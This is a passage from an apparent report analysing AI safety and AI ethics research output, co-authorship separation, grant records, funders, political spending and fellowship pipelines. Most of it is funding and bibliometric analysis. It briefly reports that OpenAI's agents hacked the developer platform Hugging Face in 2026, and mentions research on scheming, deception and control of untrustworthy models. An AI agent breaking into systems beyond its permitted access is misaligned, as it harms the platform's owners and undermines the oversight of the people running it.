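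The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers), 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The LessWrong count, made with a different classifier, shows a similar rise, from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Ethics research has grown, although Silva and Oduro describe AI safety as "overshadowing AI ethics". The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 318 in 2020, while the conferences as a whole nearly tripled in size. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, their share fell to 4.2% in 2025, although their number rose. Ethics papers also fell from about 90% to 49% of safety and ethics papers combined. The proportion of ethics papers appearing at the three specialist venues dropped from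 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so ethics researchers did not move to their own conferences.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, that safety papers replaced ethics papers. It doesn't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety had grown more slowly.

Shares can also mislead about subjects within AI safety. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, went from six papers to about eight, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because work on other subjects raised the total from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro cite this fall in share as evidence that agent foundations almost disappeared.

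### What safety papers study

Most of the newcomers experiment on language models. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Safety papers less often study people (about 1%, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers) or audit a system (0.4%, compared with 4.9%).

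Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are about governance. Another 183 papers on governance and law are in the ethics class, so anyone who counted only safety papers would miss most of the governance research at these conferences. The low count under safety is partly due to how the researchers separated safety from ethics, but even together, the two groups make up only about 3% of the safety and ethics papers combined.

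Four subjects closely tied to catastrophe also total just 28 papers: dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming by AI systems and methods for controlling systems that may be untrustworthy. These conference programmes give little support to the criticism that fear of catastrophe dominates AI safety. The field looks narrow here mainly in its methods. Silva and Oduro didn't collect company reports or preprints, which might look different.

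The two fields differ most in how often their abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups (11% for safety, 78% for ethics). However, ethics research was defined as research on harms to people and groups, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. Under the coding instructions, catastrophic risk alone also didn't count as social harm, so a paper on stopping a model from helping terrorists make a virus could count as one that mentions no harm to people. The comparison does show that safety researchers seldom write about harms such as discrimination, but not that they lack interest in people.

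Race was the main subject of the study. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention it, six of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro warn that the split between safety and race research is "partly true by construction", because their rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They chose the narrow definition of safety because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action.

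To get around the circularity, Silva and Oduro offer three measures they describe as independent of the class label. The first, how often safety papers discuss race, isn't really independent, because the label determines which papers are safety papers. The other two are better. Of the 254 race-focused papers, 55% appeared at the three ethics venues, which published 2.5% of the collection. Silva and Oduro also had the model record the vocabulary each abstract used for the racial harm, and only three abstracts used the language of safety.

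Some of these papers examined safety methods. Several found that filters for toxic language, or the training that makes a model behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. A grantmaker interested in whether safety methods work would presumably want to know this, but the researchers presented it as an ethics problem. This evidence comes from the text of the papers, so it is harder to dismiss than the count of eight papers out of 2,182.

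The labels contain errors too. When a second language model judged whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, its label matched the first model's for 85% of papers. One of the two researchers read the abstracts of papers where any of the main labels differed, and supported the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. Errors on this scale could shift the totals somewhat but couldn't produce a 38-fold rise.

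### Who writes with whom

Two communities could study different subjects and still share members. Roytburg and Miller tested this by mapping co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. They needed the language model because, in a trial on papers of known type, the safety keywords wrongly flagged 41% and the ethics keywords 56%. They ended up with 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025.

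Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is the share of links that join two authors of the same type. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1%. Their figures imply that for every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, there were about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors. If people had chosen collaborators without regard to field, roughly half of the links would have joined a safety author and an ethics author, so 83.1% indicates that the fields are strongly separated.

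Some of the measured separation between safety and ethics authors comes from how they were labelled. Roytburg and Miller classify papers by their keywords, and authors by their papers. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper makes both more likely to be labelled safety authors, and their collaboration then counts as evidence that safety authors work with each other. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers can't have written anything together in this dataset, because a joint paper would have given at least one of them a paper in the other category. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers that determined it, so the comparison doesn't correct for this. A better test would label authors by their early papers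 and then check whom they wrote with later.

The map also has a large middle. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller then asked how much the connection between the communities depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised homophily to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. They conclude that losing a few people would badly damage the exchange between the fields.

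Their own comparison weakens this conclusion, because the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration is therefore an ordinary feature of academic networks, in which a few prolific people connect everybody else, and only about five percentage points have to do with safety and ethics. Safety and ethics researchers were also further apart than expected by chance, with five steps connecting 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs instead of 21.5%. But the appendix to the preprint of *Mind the Gap!* shows that five steps connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

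The small number of authors who connect the two fields may also affect funding. A foundation that wants a reviewer who understands both fields has only a few well-known people to ask, and they are probably busy.

### Separate literatures with common problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers to find problems that the two fields could work on together. The ethics papers were everything from two ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they extended their earlier review with papers, including preprints, from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They therefore classified ethics papers by where they appeared and safety papers often by who wrote them, so an essay on superintelligence at an ethics conference would count as ethics.

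A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study found "disengagement" in 95.4% of papers. The rest divided into three groups:

- 72 papers placed the two fields' concerns side by side without engaging with the disagreements between them;
- 59 engaged with the other field and built on ideas from both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging;
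- 32 mainly attacked the other field's assumptions, and ethics papers did this about four times as often as safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but low scores can't show that anyone refused. A mathematician who proves a theorem about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The 95.4% mostly measures how specialised research papers are. The scores for the rarer groups are also uncertain. The researchers' scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

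The list of shared problems is more useful than the percentages. Researchers in both fields study how to learn what people value, how to explain a model's decisions and whether benchmarks measure what they claim to. They also worry about weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on five subjects, including how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, a filter against toxic speech can discriminate against the groups it should protect. Silva and Oduro found researchers describing this same problem only as ethics.

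Public oversight is another of the five. Among the papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety addressed questions such as how to audit companies and enforce the results, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. These numbers are small, but they conflict with the assumption that safety researchers leave the study of institutions to others. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed technical robustness. A funder who wanted to bring the fields together would find people already discussing values and governance, but almost nobody combining the two fields' engineering work.

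### What papers can say about money

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be a main cause of hostility between the fields, but they did not study it. Silva and Oduro argue that company safety frameworks influence which research is fundable, but they have no data on grants. Paper counts can't settle either question, because papers vary enormously in cost. Two fields with 1,200 papers each might have very different budgets, for example if many people in one field worked in their spare time.

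Papers are most informative about funding when the author's employer is also the funder. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five AI companies and six US universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it classifies 1,178 as safety and reliability research, a category that includes policy and the use of AI products as well as laboratory research. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities came to produce almost all the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion or misinformation.

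This fits the view that companies pay for a narrow kind of safety research. But Strauss and colleagues searched for the high-stakes subjects by keyword in titles and abstracts, and they excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe the tests they ran on a new model. Companies may also study how customers use their products and keep the results to themselves. Published papers may therefore be a poor guide to what companies spend.

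For other researchers, the best evidence is the acknowledgements, where authors thank their funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers and found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 of them, or about 5%. Other charitable funders were credited far less often, with 10 papers for the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

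The team could link only about 600 of the papers to a safety organisation or funder on its list. It also found that these organisations' share of safety papers was shrinking slightly, even as their output grew. If most safety papers come from people the specialist funders don't support, those funders have less control over what counts as safety research than their critics suppose. This partly supports the rival account, in which the field widened as new people arrived.

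But missing acknowledgements could produce the same pattern. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examined scientific papers that use AI and found no funding section or acknowledgement in 44% of them. Indirect support is even harder to trace. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was the main organisation behind 48 papers in the LessWrong count, more than any other. A foundation that funds such a programme helps produce its papers, but a trainee may thank only the programme.

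Researchers can still learn from linking papers to funders on a larger scale. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) did this for AI research in general and found that papers funded by large technology companies attracted more citations, were more insular and focused more on recent work. A similar comparison of safety and ethics papers could show whether the two fields depend on different funders. Researchers would learn much less about security and civic work this way, because data-centre standards and briefings for members of parliament don't usually become conference papers.

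Even a complete set of acknowledgements would show only which funders supported the papers that exist, not how much they gave or which applicants they turned down. It also would not show whether the 120 papers Open Philanthropy supported replaced research on other subjects or added to it.

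## What grant records show about technical, governance and civic work

Grant records show how much each funder gave, which acknowledgements in papers leave out. But funders publish totals under different headings, and some of the largest grants are missing from public databases.

AI safety funding used to be small. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates, including about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019 for spending by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, about as much as in all of 2025.

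### Who gave how much

More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include $160 million for Resolution, about two and a half times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 114 organisations in its main round that year. Coefficient Giving also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. If Epoch's grant is counted in full in 2026, when it was approved, part of that year's increase comes from money for the following two years.

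The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; it was finalising $130M in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page since taken down |
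| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The upper limit of its plans, including some work outside AI |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communications |
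| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mixed |

The table adds up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles. The field looks less dependent on one funder, provided the OpenAI Foundation and the other funders spend what Manifund expects.

But several rows in the table include money from the same people. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, nearly half of it. He offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where hired evaluators help several donors divide their money. BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, makes its own grants and has received $25.6 million from Coefficient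 Giving. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down now has more funders to try, but not all of them are independent sources of money.

The table also leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own staff. Some companies give outsiders resources other than money. Manifund lists a commitment by the chipmaker NVIDIA to provide computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That five-year total is more than most of the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, but a campaign group would have little use for computing power.

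### One foundation, several totals

Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an online reference entry, puts the foundation's AI safety spending that year at about $50 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The technical safety grants in the foundation's public database total only about $28 million. These figures are inconsistent, since 68% of $50 million is $34 million, which would mean that the foundation spent more on evaluations than on all technical safety research. Applying the 68% to the $28 million would instead give $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks.

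The totals for 2025 are closer. The foundation's own figure is $351 million, while its fund for AI lists grants worth $324 million. Manifund reached $409 million by adding a second fund, which supports opportunities across catastrophic risks. In the second half of September 2026, that fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

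Missing grants can distort comparisons between kinds of work. By November 2026 the public list for the AI fund showed 75 grants from that year, worth $241 million. According to Manifund, it left out the grants to Resolution and Redwood, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring other mathematicians into AI safety. Those three come to at least $240 million, so adding them would roughly double the total. All three are for technical work, so a critic who used the public list to argue that technical work gets too much would understate its share.

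*Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows how easily gaps in grant records can produce a false trend. Its compiler combined several funders' databases and concluded that grants from effective altruist funders had been falling since 2022. Readers pointed out missing sources, and one warned that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The compiler added better figures and withdrew the conclusion.

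Even a complete list of grants wouldn't divide the money into technical, governance, security and civic work, so anyone who wants that split has to read the grants and classify them. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $5.4 million grant for an AI governance initiative at Oxford under the same heading as $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips, $70,000 for improvements to a mathematics benchmark and $18,548 for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities.

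### Sorting grants by hand

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made few enough grants for readers to sort them themselves. In the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), it made five grants in this area:

- $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both to test whether models manipulate people;
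- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, for a public dashboard of evaluation results;
- $301,600 to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity;
- $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, for polling and press work.

Technical evaluations received $763,000 of the $1.16 million, or about two-thirds, if the grants are classified by activity. But the two manipulation projects were meant to give the EU's AI Office tests it could use to enforce the AI Act, and Founders Pledge chose them because regulators had legal powers but too few experts. Nearly all the money therefore went to governance if the grants are classified by purpose. The think tank's grant is also hard to classify, because polling the public and getting stories into newspapers is civic work, but a policy organisation is doing it to defend a government institute.

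The evaluation grants are technical, but they also make governance work more valuable, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on manipulation without a way to measure it. They may also bring more money into governance later.

A dataset compiled in 2026 is an attempt at the same kind of sorting for the whole field. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a major paper or a grant. Each has a date, a source, a research direction and the compiler's level of confidence. Seventy-nine of the entries record funding, which totals about $764 million. That is few entries for two decades, and some cover a fund's total for a year or the announced budget of a government programme rather than a single grant.

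Field-building is the largest category, at $326 million, partly because the compiler placed the UK government's AI safety taskforce there, with its budget of £100 million. The taskforce became the institute that tests frontier models, so another compiler might well have counted its budget under evaluations. That budget is larger than the dataset's entire total for evaluations, about $97 million.

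In the same dataset, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received 43% of the two combined. At face value, this is strong evidence against the claim that technical work left governance with nothing.

The 46-fold rise depends on the starting year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, three times the governance total for 2023. A chart that began in 2019 and counted the full grant in that year would show governance funding falling. If the grant were spread over its five years, it would add $11 million a year, and governance funding would still rise, but much more gradually. The technical figures have similar spikes. Of the $43 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety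 in 2017, $30 million was general support for OpenAI, which used its income for many things besides safety.

### Money and papers out of step

The dataset also compares grant money with attention, measured by the number of preprints that contain certain keywords. Interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints per dollar of recorded grants as the field average. Its matching preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while its recorded grants total about $1 million over the whole period. Governance has fewer preprints per dollar than average.

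The $1 million is best read as the sum of the few large grants whose descriptions mention interpretability. The research itself must have cost more. AI companies employ their own interpretability researchers, whose salaries aren't in any grant database. The figure also leaves out general support for a laboratory, even if half of the staff work on interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors in a single round, but the dataset rightly separates investments from grants because investors expect a return.

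Briefings and standards seldom become papers, which also helps explain why governance receives more money than its number of papers would suggest. Governance would look wasteful to a funder that measured productivity in preprints per dollar, but only because its practitioners write for other readers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is no longer treated as safety work. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second one rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Companies then found it made chatbots far more useful. Preprints on RLHF and related methods went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and most developers now treat it as an ordinary part of building a product.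 The dataset contains no grants for it.

This makes it risky to compare technical funding across years. When a safety method succeeds commercially, companies pay for it and people stop calling it safety, so the category loses some of its most successful work. A count for 2017 would include research on learning from human preferences, and a count for 2025 would probably leave most of it out. Governance work can leave the category in a similar way. If a charity funds a method of testing models and a government adopts it, taxpayers cover the later costs and the grants may end. In both cases, funding under the label "AI safety" could fall while the work grows.

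### Larger databases

Manifund has since built a much bigger database, Trace. *Announcing Trace* describes it as covering $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders since 2003. Users can search by organisation or funder and break down the money by cause area. Trace includes rough estimates, marked as such, where funders publish nothing, because Manifund considers a guess more helpful than a blank.

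Estimates improve the figure for total funding but do little to show how the money is divided between kinds of work. Trace gives a lifetime total of $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of it, so it is impossible to tell whether the other 91% favours laboratories or campaigners. The funders who publish least are also the most free to make unusual grants, so it would be unwise to assume that undisclosed grants resemble the published ones.

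A count that starts with recipients would avoid some of these problems. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes such a count, made for the training programme MATS in spring 2026. The researcher looked for every organisation working on AI safety and established or estimated its headcount and annual spending. Money that passes through two funders before it reaches a laboratory would count once, as the laboratory's spending. General support would also be easier to classify, because it could be sorted by the work the staff do. But someone would still have to decide which organisations work on AI safety.

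The field's opponents also decide how widely to define it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of warnings about AI doom, has mapped what she calls the "AI existential risk ecosystem", which according to Fortune (2025) includes hundreds of entities, among them university laboratories, non-profits and blogs. Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks portrays the movement as a coordinated machine, and the effective altruist blogger Matthew Adelstein replied that it is far less unified than that. A wide definition helps critics who want to show that the movement is rich and powerful, and it also helps a field that wants to look welcoming. These motives don't make the total wrong, but a list of organisations with similar vocabulary doesn't show that they share a plan or a budget.

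### Did governance lose money?

The figures suggest that governance work received more money as the field grew. The hand-sorted dataset shows a rise up to 2023, even if the 46-fold figure exaggerates it. Newer funders also spend heavily on governance. Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and on building safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe. Its grantees, according to Manifund, include the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. AI governance is the only AI programme that Macroscopic lists by name. If Astralis and Macroscopic each spend close to their planned $100 million in 2026, governance organisations will probably receive more from these two funders that year than the dataset records for governance from all funders in 2023.

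Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists two grants to the centre in November 2024, worth $1 million together, and two in February 2025, worth $3.4 million together. The increase may reflect growth or just the usual timing of renewals. Resolution's grant was nearly fifty times as large as the two February grants combined.

Governance's share of spending has probably fallen at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, even though the amount rose. The foundation's spending on technical safety, security and field-building will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026 if it reaches $1 billion, and governance spending would have had to grow as fast to keep its share. The foundation did not announce a total for governance alongside those figures, but a sixfold rise in two years seems unlikely for a programme that closed its open call in January 2026.

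Technical grants probably did not take money from governance work at Coefficient Giving, which describes staff time as the main limit on what it can do. If it had refused the $160 million to Resolution, someone would still have had to find and investigate a think tank before the money could go there.

Technical grants could still crowd out other work by using up staff time. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on AI at the foundation, which at $1 billion a year means more than $13 million for each of them. However they define AI safety, grantmakers with that much to distribute have reason to prefer one large grant to a familiar laboratory over forty small ones to community groups. But the foundation organises most of its AI teams by theme, so technical grants don't draw on everyone's time. For example, it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work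 in Washington, a role that would not involve interpretability grants.

*Historical EA funding data* applied a rough version of the levels test to a related question, whether the AI boom had taken money from other work on long-term risks, such as pandemics. It found that Open Philanthropy's AI funding had risen while its funding for the other work had stayed about the same. One reader found this hard to believe, because several well-known organisations that study global catastrophes had shrunk. Both could be right, since the total can stay the same while the recipients change. The same may be true of governance, where total funding could rise because of grants to new think tanks in Washington and Brussels while older or more academic groups get less.

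### Civic money from other donors

Much of the new money for civic work comes from foundations that seldom call their work AI safety. In late 2025 ten of them launched Humanity AI, a coalition whose open call was among those compared earlier. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, as much as Astralis hopes to move in 2026.

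Only a little of Humanity AI's money has passed through the coalition's shared fund so far. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million awarded in May 2026 and $10 million set aside for the open call. According to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026), nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Pulitzer Center (which supports journalism) and the DAIR Institute (founded by *Gender Shades* co-author Timnit Gebru). A further $3 million pays for a civic education programme about AI.

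The shared fund is only part of the promise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* reports that the partners would first coordinate their separate grants, then pool money the following year. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, for example, announces grants that the foundation made alone and counts as support for the initiative. An observer could accurately report either $18 million or $500 million for Humanity AI. The foundations describe the money as new, but they already supported labour groups and journalism, and some of those grantees would have turned to AI anyway.

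This money weakens the claim that a narrow definition leaves civic work short of funds, at least in the US. DAIR and AI Now don't need the approval of anyone who worries about superintelligence. The two groups of funders also overlap, since the Packard Foundation belongs to the coalition and has paid for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But the coalition's grants are much smaller than the technical ones. Resolution alone is receiving twenty times the total of the first round of Humanity AI grants.

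AI safety funders may also give less to civic work because other funders already support it. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger responded to the criticism that his foundation neglects American democracy. He said that it does spend money there, but that it doesn't spend more partly because the subject is "not as neglected" as others. A funder who reasons this way will give less wherever other donors are active. Humanity AI's $500 million might therefore lead Coefficient Giving to leave civic work to others, and its grant records would then look the same as if it had defined AI safety narrowly.

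The total for civic work also depends on what one chooses to count. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions a separate plan by the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders to spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others who help Americans in difficulty. The plan is meant to serve the public good, but it funds the use of AI rather than work to reduce its harms, so it belongs in none of the four categories.

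### Elections and journalism

Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that, by mid-October 2026, AI safety groups and individual donors had put $48 million into that year's US elections to support candidates from both parties who favour regulation. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million between a non-profit and a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates.

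Their main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and took in no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had dropped plans for a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected.

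The $48 million is about six times the first round of Humanity AI grants, but it does not prove that the field now embraces the civic work that a broad definition of AI safety includes. Most of it pays for political campaigns, and an advertisement for a candidate does not directly help a union that wants to audit a hospital's software. US law also bars charities from supporting candidates, so a foundation could not have given this money to a laboratory or a tenants' group instead.

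Some donors' reasons for giving also had little to do with how anyone defines AI safety. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future raise money, because he feared that politicians would be too frightened of a rich opponent to speak out. This is crowding in, though the spending that prompted his came from people who wanted less regulation.

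Journalism gets smaller amounts, some of it from people close to AI safety. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is pledging that sum by the end of 2027 for mainstream and independent coverage of AI, including grants to newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, an older AI safety charity, funds people who make videos and other content about AI risk. Its largest grants for 2025 went to a research centre and an academic association, but $1 million of its $7.1 million went to the media company HITRECORD. These media grants would count as civic work under almost any classification scheme, but they don't necessarily widen the range of harms that the public hears about. A funder can pay for a new method, such as journalism, and still choose stories about the risks it was already worried about.

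### Fortunes made from AI

The next wave of donations may come largely from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both planned to list on the stock market, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Coefficient Giving is popular with Anthropic's executives and expects to advise some of these donors, but Berger said it had "basically no idea" how much would come its way.

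Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies. Stan's example is Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI called in after its agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far came from Facebook shares, so the grant is a better example of what could happen than of what is happening now. If AI shares pay for the next grant, a crash in their price would shrink the budget for investigating AI companies, perhaps just after the accident that caused it.

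This kind of dependence could also tilt funding between kinds of work. Any donor with a fortune in AI shares has the same financial reason as the OpenAI Foundation to avoid campaigns to restrict AI, but no such reason to avoid funding interpretability research, which may even improve the products. If so, technical work should do best with donors who own AI shares, however anyone defines the field, and a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the donors' interests for the effect of a definition.

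Election spending is evidence that people with shares in AI companies don't always donate in ways that protect those shares. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to oppose Leading the Future, and Hashim and Irwin describe Public First, which has spent millions supporting candidates who want regulation, as backed by Anthropic. However, it is easier for employees to support rules that their employer says it can accept than to support a ban, so a harder test would be whether they also fund campaigns to stop the companies from building their next models.

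Some funders have adopted rules to protect their independence. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it and its main funding partner by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from a policy it supports. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026. Once it does, researchers could compare its grants with those of Astralis by kind of work and by how much each project would constrain AI companies. Two foundations are too few to isolate the effect of owning shares, but the comparison would at least show whether the OpenAI Foundation leaves out work that threatens the value of its stake.

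## What training programmes and job counts show about careers and prestige

A funder's idea of AI safety influences people's careers through training programmes. Newcomers to the field usually need a mentor and a first project. Fellowships provide both, so the projects they offer affect who later applies for grants.

### What mentors offer

Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the publicly advertised projects and mentors of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each one by research theme. Garg had been applying for AI safety jobs, mostly without success, and treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the field needs.

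The choice of programmes limits what such a count can show about governance. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and Talos, which trains people for European policy work, run their own fellowships, so a low share for governance in Garg's sample could mean that governance mentors advertise elsewhere. The four programmes in the sample also aren't purely technical. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including a search for signs of deception inside a model and a study of what people who screen DNA orders can learn from other regulation. According to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal's mentors have offered projects on mechanistic interpretability, legal evaluations and the strategies of middle powers.

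Governance has its own career ladder. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts programmes by stage and into three tracks, which are policy, technical research, and a mixture of operations, communications and general roles. On the policy track, someone might start with GovAI or Talos and move on to Horizon, which places people in Washington. The post describes its sorting as partly guesswork. It has no track for organising or for work with affected communities.

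One reason may be that a programme can offer only projects that somebody will supervise. Most mentors already work in the field, so the projects resemble the work that funders paid for a few years earlier. A neglected kind of work needs senior people to train junior ones, so it can stay small for a long time even if nobody decides to exclude it.

Like calls for proposals, project lists don't record people who read them and didn't apply, and career advice may have turned others away before they saw the lists. Even perfectly coding every project couldn't show whether there are too few civic places or too few people who want them.

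### Who gets in

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application process that ended in rejection. It included two references, a general application, separate applications to individual mentors, a timed coding test and a further work test. yeedrag had heard that the cohort's acceptance rate was 8%. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an earlier guide that gives a range of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, which is consistent with yeedrag's secondhand figure. The same guide gives acceptance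 rates of about 20% for part-time remote programmes and about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, which received more than 2,000 applications.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* says that applicants need both research and engineering skills for experimental work. Research skills include designing an experiment and noticing what is missing from the results, while engineering means writing code that works and running experiments with it. The guide estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do experimental rather than theoretical work. A coding test is a sensible way to choose people for that work, but it also excludes most lawyers and campaigners, and would do so even if nobody at MATS thought their work was unimportant.

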